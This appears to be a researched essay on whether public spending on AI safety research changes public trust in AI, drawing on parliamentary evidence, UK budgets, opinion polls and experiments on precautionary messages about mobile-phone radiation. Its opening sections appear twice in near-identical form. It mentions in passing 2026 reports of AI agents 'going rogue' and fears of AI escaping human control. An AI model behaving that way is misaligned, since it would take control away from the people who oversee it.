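# Does public investment in AI safety research raise or lower public trust in deployed AI systems?

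## The claim that funding safety research builds public trust

Governments fund research into how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail and how people can keep control of them. The main reason they give is safety, but they often add that the public will trust AI more once people know that somebody competent is working on its dangers. This claim about public opinion could be false even if the research is excellent. Someone who hears that the state is spending millions to keep AI from escaping human control may feel better protected, but may also conclude that such an escape is possible, perhaps without having considered it before.

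An early and unusually well-documented discussion of the claim took place in the British parliament. In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the resulting report, drew on 67 written submissions and 12 witnesses. Because the committee footnoted its statements and published the evidence, readers can check who said that precaution would build trust, and on what grounds.

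### What the witnesses asked for

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, made the proposal closest to what people now call horizon scanning. In his April 2016 submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that no single intervention could deal decisively with long-term AI, because its timing depended on research that nobody had yet done. He said government would always be "scanning a moving horizon". He therefore asked for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to keep technologists, academics and policymakers working together, and to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term because he expected short-term business to crowd out everything else otherwise.

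Price made no claim about public trust. When he wrote about trust, he meant the trust that companies, academics and policymakers need before they will share work with one another. He argued that horizon scanning would make the country better prepared, and his case for it depends on that claim.

According to the committee, Price's Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute jointly made a different proposal, a "Warnock-style" commission. Mary Warnock chaired Britain's inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology in the early 1980s, when in vitro fertilisation was new and alarmed many people. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that the Future of Humanity Institute also proposed regulatory bodies for industry and government.

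Warnock was also mentioned at the first hearing, on 24 May 2016. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's machine learning working group praised the way her commission had worked and the way a fertilisation authority had followed it. He contrasted this with genetically modified crops, where he thought public engagement had come too late. But Warnock's inquiry led to a set of limits and a regulator. If it reassured people, the reason may be the rules or the long public argument that preceded them, so it is a stretch to apply the lesson to a research budget.

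The argument most directly about trust was an analogy with flying. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for the state's research funders, told the MPs that people are comfortable in aircraft because they know that a civil aviation authority oversees the industry and that investigators look into every accident. He expected AI to need something similar. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, made the case more fully in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*. He wrote that people generally trust a technology if it brings benefits, is safe and well regulated, and faces robust investigation when accidents happen. Airliners meet all these conditions, and they owe their safety record to tough certification and accident investigation as well as good design. Winfield asked whether driverless cars should have their own equivalents of the Civil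 Aviation Authority and the accident investigators.

This is plausible, and I suspect most people who hear it nod along.

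## The claim that funding safety research builds public trust

Governments fund research into how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail and how people can keep control of them. The main reason they give is safety, but they often add that the public will trust AI more once people know that somebody competent is working on its dangers. This second reason is a claim about public opinion, and it could be false even if the research is excellent. Someone who hears that the state is spending millions on the problem of AI escaping human control may feel better protected, but may also conclude, perhaps for the first time, that AI might escape human control.

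An early, well-documented discussion of the claim took place in the British parliament. In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the resulting report, drew on 67 written submissions and 12 witnesses. The committee footnoted its statements and published the evidence, so readers can see who promised that precaution would build trust, and on what grounds.

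### What the witnesses asked for

The proposal closest to what people now call horizon scanning came from Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission of April 2016, he argued that no single decisive intervention could deal with long-term AI, because its timing depended on research that nobody had yet done, so government would always be "scanning a moving horizon". He therefore asked for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to keep technologists, academics and policymakers working together, and to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term because he expected that short-term business would otherwise crowd out everything else.

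Price wrote about the trust that companies, academics and policymakers need before they will share work with one another, but he made no claim about public trust. He argued that watching for future developments would make the country better prepared.

Price's Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute jointly proposed something different. According to the committee, they wanted a "Warnock-style" commission. Mary Warnock chaired Britain's inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology in the early 1980s, when in vitro fertilisation was new. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that the Future of Humanity Institute also proposed regulatory bodies for industry and government.

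Warnock also came up at the first hearing, on 24 May 2016. In the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's machine learning working group praised how her commission had worked and how a fertilisation authority had followed it. He contrasted this with genetically modified crops, where he thought public engagement had come too late. But Warnock's inquiry led to limits and a regulator. If it reassured the public, the reason may have been the rules or the public debate that preceded them, and it is a stretch to apply the lesson to research funding.

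The argument that dealt most directly with trust compared AI with flying. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for the state's research funders, told the MPs that people are comfortable in aircraft because they know a civil aviation authority oversees the industry and investigators look into accidents. He expected AI to need something similar. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, made the case more fully in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*. He wrote that people generally trust a technology if it brings benefits, is safe and well regulated, and faces robust investigation when accidents happen. Airliners meet all these conditions, and he attributed their safety to tough certification and accident investigation as well as good design. He asked whether driverless cars should have their own equivalents of the Civil Aviation Authority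 and the accident investigators.

The analogy is plausible, but it is hard to draw a conclusion from it. Airliners are regulated and almost never crash, so passengers may be calm for either reason. Nelson's version assumes that passengers know about the regulator and think of it. Neither he nor Winfield offered a survey or an experiment to test this, though researchers have since tested parts of the argument. The argument also covers rules, certificates and crash investigations, but not research funding.

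Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute was the witness who did ask for research. When the MP Graham Stringer asked how anyone could verify that a learning system was still doing what its makers intended, Cotton-Barratt answered that there should be more research on that question. He said the main problem was that too few people were working on it. He linked such research to confidence, saying that the better people understand how a system reaches its decisions, the more confidence they can have in it and the happier they will be to deploy it. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, went further, suggesting that few people would ever follow the algorithms, but that they might learn to trust a verification process between them and the machine.

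This is a reasonable account of how safety research could raise trust, but it depends on the research producing a tool that works. Nobody at the hearing argued that the spending alone would raise trust.

### What the committee concluded, and on what evidence

The committee linked early scrutiny to public trust in three places, more firmly in some than in others. In paragraph 38, which introduces the ethical and legal issues, it describes both maximising the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks as essential to building public trust. In paragraph 62 it says more cautiously that a secure regulatory environment "may also help" to build trust. In paragraph 71, a formal conclusion, it calls careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI an important step towards public dialogue about AI systems and trust in them over time.

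The committee gave little evidence for these statements, although its inquiry began because ministers could not show the evidence behind a policy. Paragraphs 38 and 71 cite nothing for the link to trust, and paragraph 62 relies on Winfield and Nelson's aviation analogy. Elsewhere the committee noted that some witnesses saw public dialogue as a way to build trust and acceptance, but the footnotes cite more witnesses' opinions. It also cited Nesta, an innovation foundation, for a different claim, that opaque decisions in high-stakes uses can breed mistrust.

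A second difficulty is that the analogy with flying supports regulation as the way to build trust, yet the committee said in paragraph 71 that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation of AI. This view is in keeping with warnings from the industry body techUK and others that early rules could stifle innovation. The committee relied on scrutiny to build trust instead. That may be right, but the witnesses had not argued for it. Unlike an aviation authority, which can ground an aircraft, a panel that studies the implications of AI has no power to take a system out of use.

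Winfield cited Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, in which the share of respondents with a positive overall attitude to robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. Among people with experience of robots, 82% were positive, compared with 60% of people without it, and 89% of respondents thought that the technology needed careful management. The last figure shows that people want careful management, but not whether it makes them trust robots more. The gap between experienced and inexperienced respondents does not establish that experience improves attitudes, because people who like robots may be the ones who seek them out.

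Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, offered the committee another theory of what makes people accept a technology, arguing in *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* that success depends largely on whether government develops policy that responds to public concerns, with dialogue built into policymaking. The committee was sympathetic, and had come across a small example of the public being left out. In March 2016 Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science, hosted a workshop on robotics policy "and the Public", to which it invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders.

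The committee finally recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of recent and potential developments, establish principles, and advise the government on any regulation it thought necessary. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, campaigning organisations and the public, and it would run a wide programme of public dialogue. Its permanence resembled Price's proposal, but its breadth was closer to Warnock. Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, also compared it to Warnock, according to Alphr's *Government not ready for the impact of artificial intelligence, MPs claim*. The recommendation left out Price's exclusively long-term remit and the office of the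 Chief Scientific Adviser. The commission would have produced principles and advice, not funded technical safety research.

The 2016 record contains an argument for long-term monitoring with no claim about trust, an argument that regulation would do much to build trust, and an argument that technical research would build trust if it worked. The popular claim that funding safety research makes people trust AI draws on all three.

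### What "trust" and the other terms mean

Much of the confusion comes from using "trust" to mean several things. Trust is willingness to rely on something that might fail, which can be a system or an institution. A patient who acts on a diagnosis from software trusts the system, while one who assumes the medicines regulator has checked the software trusts an institution. People can have either kind of trust without the other, as when a passenger thinks highly of the aviation authority but refuses to board a particular model of aircraft.

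Concern, which researchers call risk perception, is how worried or threatened people say they feel. It can change independently of trust. Someone may worry a good deal about where AI is heading and still ask a chatbot for recipes. A survey that finds rising concern therefore does not show that trust is falling, or vice versa.

Trustworthiness is whether a system or an institution deserves trust, whatever people think of it. Safety research aims first to improve trustworthiness. A laboratory can make a model much more reliable without users hearing about it, and advertising can raise trust in a model that has not improved. Cotton-Barratt's evidence was mainly about trustworthiness, whereas Nelson and Winfield explained how trust in an institution might turn into trust in a system.

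Public investment in AI safety research means government money for research on making AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless, including the budgets of state AI safety institutes. The term excludes rules, licences and inspections, although ministers often announce them in the same speech as the funding. Horizon scanning is organised, continuing work to spot risks and opportunities before they arrive. Deployed AI systems are the products and services that people already use or are subject to, such as a voice assistant or a program that sorts job applications. Price wrote only about the long term, and it is unclear whether worry or relief about a machine several decades away affects how people feel about the assistant on their phone.

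A precautionary measure is a protective step that an authority takes before anyone has shown that a harm exists. People may take it as a danger signal, inferring that the risk must be real because the authorities are acting on it, or they may infer that they are better protected because somebody competent is working on the risk, which is the safeguard effect. Reassurance is official communication meant to lower concern. One reason to distinguish it from research is that a ministry can issue it without having found anything out.

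### What the state spends, and how ministers defend it

Britain now regularly funds the work that Cotton-Barratt said too few people were doing. The AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT expects to spend on research and development over that period, and roughly a sixth of what the Met Office, the national weather service, gets.

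According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government announced a further £120 million for the institute in October 2026, half as much again as the whole four-year plan, and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The institute also backs the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable and reliable. Since December 2025, the institute has coordinated a network on AI measurement and evaluation whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore.

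When ministers defended this work in 2026, they repeatedly mentioned trust, but seldom as a direct result of research spending. On 8 January Lord Leong told the House of Lords that "Trust is what turns safety into growth", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He had just mentioned the government's plans for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether AI products do what their sellers promise. Three weeks later Baroness Lloyd told the House that public trust was "vital to AI adoption" when explaining why the international evaluation network matters (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She mentioned the £15 million for alignment research and the institute's horizon scanning separately, as ways to find and reduce risks. Neither minister cited evidence that any of these activities changes what the public thinks.

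Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* made the claim more plainly, presenting a £5 million programme of grants, worth up to £200,000 each, as a way to bolster public confidence in AI and so increase its adoption. The government justified its far larger announcement of October 2026 differently, arguing that the economic opportunities of AI depended on infrastructure, public services and businesses that could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise emphasised keeping the country safe from threats. That argument would hold even if safety spending had no effect on trust.

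The Warnock proposal also still has support. In the January debate, Baroness Harding asked the government to consider a similar inquiry for AI. She credited the original with settling public opinion and with a 14-day limit on embryo research that has lasted 40 years. She said the AI Security Institute does good scientific work on what models do, but that somebody also needs to ask what they should do. If she is right about how Warnock calmed the public, a larger budget for model testing would not have the same effect.

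### From a budget line to an opinion

For public money to change how people feel about the AI they use, several things have to happen, and each can go wrong separately.

1. People notice the research. Nobody can draw a conclusion from a budget they have never heard of. Suppose that one person in ten noticed, and that trust rose by five percentage points in that group. The national figure would move by half a point, which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect.

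2. They infer danger. News of safety research rarely arrives alone. Lord Leong described the £15 million for alignment in reply to a question about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, in a debate where several peers had spoken of human extinction. Blackwood opened the first hearing in 2016 by recalling Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon".

3. They infer protection. The same news can produce this inference, in the same person and at the same moment, so the effect on trust depends on which of the two is stronger.

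4. They judge the funder. A grant from a government that people think competent and honest may reassure them. A government that defends safety work as a means to growth and adoption, as ministers did in 2026, gives a suspicious listener something to work with.

5. They hear the findings, which may be good or bad. Nelson told the MPs that trials of driverless cars in California had shown lower accident rates than ordinary driving, and he thought that such proof should put fears aside. Jim Dowd, one of the MPs, replied that beating a bad driver was not a firm enough basis. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, and an honest testing programme will sometimes have to report that a safeguard failed.

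6. Their view of the AI they use changes, or it does not. Someone might come away with more trust in the institute, more concern about future AI, and exactly the same habits with the assistant on their phone.

Safety research can also affect trust among people who are unaware of it. If the research prevents failures, people will have fewer bad experiences with AI and may rely on it more, much as passengers may trust airliners because they so seldom crash. This effect would build up slowly, and a survey about government research would not detect it.

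## Whether people notice the research, and how opinion moved as spending grew

Nobody seems to have measured how many people have heard of government spending on AI safety research. Pollsters have asked about chatbots, job losses and human extinction, but no published poll appears to ask whether people know that Britain has an AI Security Institute or that the United States set up a similar body.

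### Who has heard of the institutes

The nearest available figures suggest that few people have noticed publicly funded AI safety research. In a British government survey of 1,189 adults, *AI skills for life and work*, 97% had heard of AI but only 17% could explain it in detail. Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* describes a 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 75% could not name any way the government uses AI. Appian, which sells automation software to public bodies, commissioned that survey, and using AI in public services is different from testing it for dangers. But if most people cannot name a use of AI in services they deal with, probably few could name a research directorate they have no contact with.

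Similarly, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that 40% of UK adults did not know that leading AI laboratories were trying to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety about eight months earlier.

Name recognition could understate the effect, since people may have a vague sense that the government is looking into AI safety without remembering which organization is doing the work. A good survey would ask about both general awareness and specific names.

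### What people say when a pollster describes an institute

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours tighter regulation, polled 1,228 people online between 19 and 21 January 2025. It described the US AI Safety Institute to respondents first, so they did not need to have heard of it. The description presented the institute as a government initiative that evaluates AI's capabilities and risks, develops safety guidelines and tries to limit harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. The pollsters then asked whether Congress should authorise the institute in law so that it would survive a change of administration. Of the respondents, 56% supported this, 12% opposed it and 32% were not sure. Support was highest among Democrats (63%), but more Republicans supported the idea (48%) than opposed it (14%).

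The wording favored the institute because it mentioned no cost and gave no argument against it, although AIPI gave both sides in some of its other questions. Even so, a third of respondents had no opinion, as one would expect if they were hearing of the institute for the first time.

Support was lower for proposals closer to research. A bill that would also set up testing facilities at government laboratories, fund prize competitions and share datasets had 47% support and 16% opposition. This question left out most of the flattering description, so the extra activities may not explain the lower support. A proposed foundation to channel private money to the institute's parent agency, which the question described as "strapped for federal funding", had 43% support.

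None of this measures trust in AI. In the same sample, 50% said they were somewhat or mostly concerned about the growth of AI and 25% said they were excited. People can want a safety institute because they distrust AI, just as they can want more police because they feel unsafe. The survey also can't show whether hearing about the institute changed anyone's feelings, because AIPI asked about concern in the first question and described the institute in the eighth. Reversing the order for a random half of the sample would have been a simple way to test for that effect.

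People who are about equally worried about AI can differ widely in their support for funding AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025, in which 46.5% supported federal funding for research involving AI. The question covered AI research in general, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Support was 32% among people with little confidence in science as an institution and 62% among those with a lot, yet similar shares of the two groups, 53% and 48% respectively, rated AI as highly risky for society.

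When pollsters offer people a choice, they tend to prefer rules to research. In a January 2025 survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), respondents preferred a ban on building larger AI systems until more research had proved them safe over no regulation, by 48% to 18%. But they preferred mandatory safety measures, certified by a government board, over the ban by 58% to 20%. Mandatory standards also beat every alternative in AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. Anyone who cites such polls as evidence of demand for safety research is misreading support for mandatory rules.

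### How concern has moved since 2021

The most useful American series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked nearly the same question six times. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest reading, from June 2026, has a sample of 3,488 and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. These are the results that Pew Research Center (2026) published:

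| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest.

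Almost the whole increase in concern, 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023, before any state AI safety institute existed. Britain created the first after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. As institutes opened and their budgets grew, the figure went from 52% to 51% to 50% and back to 52%, which is no change given the margin of error. The table therefore does not show concern rising with government spending on safety. A more likely cause of the jump is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before the December 2022 interviews. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, suggest that more capable systems, more public attention and more personal experience of AI all contributed.

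Gallup's figures moved differently. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Depending on the years chosen, these figures could be used to argue that safety institutes either calm people or frighten them. Gallup also asked whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with at least some trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 but remained above its 2023 level, even though the harm figure had almost returned to where it started.

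A Rutgers University project tracks confidence in AI to act in the public interest. According to its report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, overall confidence stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. It seems unlikely that a research budget pushed the parties in opposite directions. The change of president in January 2025 is a more obvious possible cause. The project surveys online volunteers rather than a random sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain swings this large in both parties.

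Growth in safety spending is better documented in Britain, but the evidence on public opinion there is thinner. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* compares October 2023, just before the institute opened, with a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults. The share who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If the earlier sample was about as large, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the four-point rise is small and only just detectable. It also cannot reflect the extra money that ministers announced in October 2026, after the survey.

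### The polls of autumn 2026

Several American polls from September and October 2026 seem to show alarm, but they asked about different things. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that, of 2,140 adults the AP-NORC Center interviewed between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at roughly the right pace. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked about their day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, little changed from March.

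In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, shortly after prominent warnings about AI, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). But Navigator Research found on 1–5 October that opinion of AI had improved, with 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026). Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October, and Park (2026) reported in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that people had become more worried that AI was moving too fast.

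Within about a month, pollsters reported that concern was rising quickly, that expectations of harm had barely changed, and that AI had become more popular. All three findings may be accurate, but someone who compares just one with a spending announcement can reach almost any conclusion, depending on which they choose.

### Why the trends cannot settle the question

Even a consistent rise in concern would have too many possible causes for a trend line to isolate the effect of government research grants. AI use grew quickly over the same period. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in August 2026. Fear for jobs grew too. Pew found that 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years in August 2024, and 71% did in June 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly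 wary of AI*, report that concern has been rising among young adults in particular, and Park finds that the same group is driving a rise in worry about AI's effects on education and the environment. Company leaders' warnings and reports of AI agents going rogue were other possible causes in 2026.

Public worry about AI may also lead governments to spend more on safety research. Support for regulating AI was growing before the institutes existed. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which it rose from 66% to 80% in Britain and from 57% to 66% in the United States between 2020 and 2022. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans want more regulation, up six points since December 2025. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control should be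 a high priority for the government. Such polls give ministers a reason to fund safety research. Spending and worry would then rise together even if the spending had no effect on worry, or reduced it somewhat.

A flat trend in opinion is no more informative than a rising one, because so few people are likely to have noticed the spending. With two surveys the size of Pew's latest, a national change has to reach roughly two and a half points to stand out from sampling error. If we again suppose that one person in ten has heard of the research, the news would have to change the answers of a quarter of those people, all in the same direction, to move the national figure that much, and news rarely does that. Pew's steady 50–52% is therefore consistent with the research meaningfully reassuring the few who noticed it, alarming them to the same degree, or having no effect.

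### What a usable comparison would need

A better test would compare places or periods that differ in safety spending and in little else. Britain and the United States are one possible comparison. In October 2023, 48% of Britons thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and the American figure given by Dreksler and colleagues was 49%. Suppose Britain then spent much more per person on safety research, and a pollster put the same question to both countries in 2026. If the share had risen by eight points in the United States and four in Britain, that would be weak evidence that the spending helped. If it had risen by four points in Britain and not at all in the United States, that would be weak evidence that the spending hurt. The evidence would be weak because the two countries also differ in their politics, their newspapers and the size of their AI industries, and because the United States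 set up an institute too.

Data from more countries would help, such as the other members of the international network that Britain coordinates, which did not all begin this work at the same time or on the same scale. Researchers could ask the same questions in each country before and after funding starts to check whether opinion shifts. They would still have to account for the fact that countries with more worried publics probably start funding sooner. The best evidence would come from budgets that rose or fell for reasons unrelated to public opinion, such as a general spending cut.

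If a government announces new money for AI safety research while a poll is under way, researchers can also compare people interviewed just before the announcement with those interviewed just after. They would need a large sample, a question about whether respondents had heard the news, and separate questions about trust in the institute, trust in the AI people already use, and concern about future AI.

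No study appears to have compared public opinion of AI with spending on safety research yet, and most of the surveys needed to do so don't exist. Dreksler and colleagues found no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and found that pollsters word their questions too differently for easy comparison. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes the same problem and lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few that allow comparison over time. One covers whether working Americans fear losing their jobs to automation, and the other covers whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Neither could show whether a government's safety research had made people more willing to rely on AI.

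## How a visible precaution can be read as a sign of danger

Experiments can separate the effect of a government's actions from everything else in the news, which polls cannot do. Researchers give some people a text that mentions a precautionary measure and others the same text without it, then compare how worried the two groups are. Psychologists have run a long series of such experiments about mobile phones.

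Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that the radio-frequency electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts harm anyone below the recommended exposure limits. But scientists cannot rule out harm, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer classes the fields from phones as possibly carcinogenic. Several European governments took precautions without waiting for proof, partly to calm the public. Ministers who think AI safety research will build confidence expect a similar effect.

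### Two predictions and a first test

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, pointed out that nobody seemed to have checked whether precautions calm people. They set out two opposite predictions. Precautions might increase people's trust in those who manage the risk, and that trust might make them feel less at risk, which is a version of the safeguard effect. Or precautions might signal danger and make people feel more at risk.

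For their first experiment, in October 2003, they recruited 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria, with a median age of 24. All of them read that people were debating the risks of "electrosmog", a popular word for these fields, and that the international commission on radiation protection considered the current exposure limits adequate. One group read nothing about precautions. The other three groups each read one additional sentence:

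- The commission nevertheless recommends keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities, as a precaution, want masts kept away from schools, day-care centres and hospitals.
- Switzerland, as a precaution, has made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

Half of each group also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. The eight texts (a 4 × 2 design) combined four versions of the precaution with the presence or absence of this statement, and the researchers assigned them at random.

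Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. The average was higher in all three precaution groups than in the group that read about no precaution. The difference was statistically significant for the stricter limits and the protected sites, and borderline for the advice to minimise exposure (p = 0.074; chance alone would produce a gap that large about seven times in a hundred). Ratings did not differ measurably among the three precaution groups. The choice of text accounted for about 5% of the variation in how threatened people felt.

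Wiedemann and Schütz also checked whether the people in the precaution groups happened to be more anxious to begin with. Before handing out the texts, they had asked everyone about six other risks, including nuclear power, smoking and crime. The groups gave similar answers on all six.

The sentence about scientific uncertainty had no detectable effect on felt threat or on how good people thought the science was. This is odd, because uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. The researchers suggested that the sentence may have been too weak. Everyone had already read that a debate was going on, so it may have told them little new. People may also pay more attention to what authorities do than to what scientists doubt, but this experiment cannot show that, because only the Swiss example described something a government had done. The other two examples, a recommendation and a local demand,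 raised felt threat by similar amounts, so participants may have just noticed that other people were worried.

The second experiment, in March 2004, had 84 participants from the same university and a 2 × 2 design. This time, half the participants read that many local authorities, as a precaution, wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Half of each group again read the sentence about uncertainty. The researchers now also asked, "How much do you trust that the health protection of the public is ensured?"

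Trust was lower among those who had read about participation (p = 0.021). They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Admitting uncertainty again made no difference. The fall in trust, calculated from the published statistics, was about half a standard deviation, but with only 84 people, the true figure could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large.

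Wiedemann and Schütz took the result as evidence against the idea that precautions raise trust. However, it was a weak test of the safeguard effect, because giving people a say in where a mast goes does not make the mast safer. Someone reading the text could reasonably conclude that the authorities wanted to share the blame. The first experiment involved more substantial protection but did not measure trust.

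### What happened when researchers repeated the experiment

*The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger Swiss test that surveyed 639 people at two universities, one German-speaking and one French-speaking. Precautions again raised concern and did not raise trust, and the researchers warned that precautions taken merely to reassure the public will probably fail. But the fall in trust did not reappear, and the experiment found no effect on trust in either direction, according to *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), a dissertation that reviews this research.

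*When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reported a follow-up experiment in nine countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. Its 5 × 2 × 2 design varied the precaution, whether the text emphasised risk or safety, and whether people rated phones or masts first. All 3,902 participants were university students of the social sciences or humanities. The results only partly supported the prediction that precautions raise concern. Effects were weaker than before, less often statistically significant, and different from country to country. The results did not support the hope that precautions lower concern.

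A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, gives a better estimate of the size of the effect. In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (2019), Boehmert (spelled Böhmert in the dissertation), Freudenstein and Wiedemann found that information about precautions raised concern about phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and concern about masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24).

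An effect of 0.16 is small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. If someone picked one reader at random from each group, the reader who had seen the precaution would be more concerned about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if precautions had no effect. In an earlier version of the analysis, in his dissertation, Böhmert also looked at concern about electromagnetic fields in general, which is closest to what Wiedemann and Schütz asked about. The average effect was similar, at 0.15, but the interval included zero.

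### Who reacts, and whether it matters

Böhmert investigated who becomes more concerned after reading about precautions, whether better wording could prevent this, and whether the added concern has any consequences. *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2017), a study of 298 university students, found that the effect depended on trait anxiety, the general tendency to be anxious, and that the pattern differed between men and women. Böhmert concludes that precautions mainly raise concern among people who are not anxious by nature. The students who read about precautions rated the threat differently from the other students but were no more anxious at that moment.

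Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, tried to remove the effect by explaining the advice better. They surveyed 1,717 Australians, chosen to resemble the general population in age, gender and region, and divided them into six groups. One group read nothing. The second read that current limits were safe, and the third also read advice such as using a headset. The other three read the advice with an explanation of why the authorities gave it, why it worked, or both.

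The advice alone did not clearly raise concern. On a seven-point scale, people rated the danger of the fields during a call at 4.07 if they had read nothing, 4.21 if they had read that the limits were safe, and 4.35 if they had also read the advice. These differences could be due to chance. Explaining that the advice was only meant to give worried people something they could do made no clear difference either.

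Explaining the advice backfired. People who read only the advice rated the danger to someone who takes no precautions at 4.55, while those who also read why the advice worked rated it at 5.05. The explanation did not change ratings of the danger to someone who takes precautions. To explain why a headset helps, the researchers had to tell people that their own phone was a larger source of exposure than a nearby mast, and many readers probably remembered that part.

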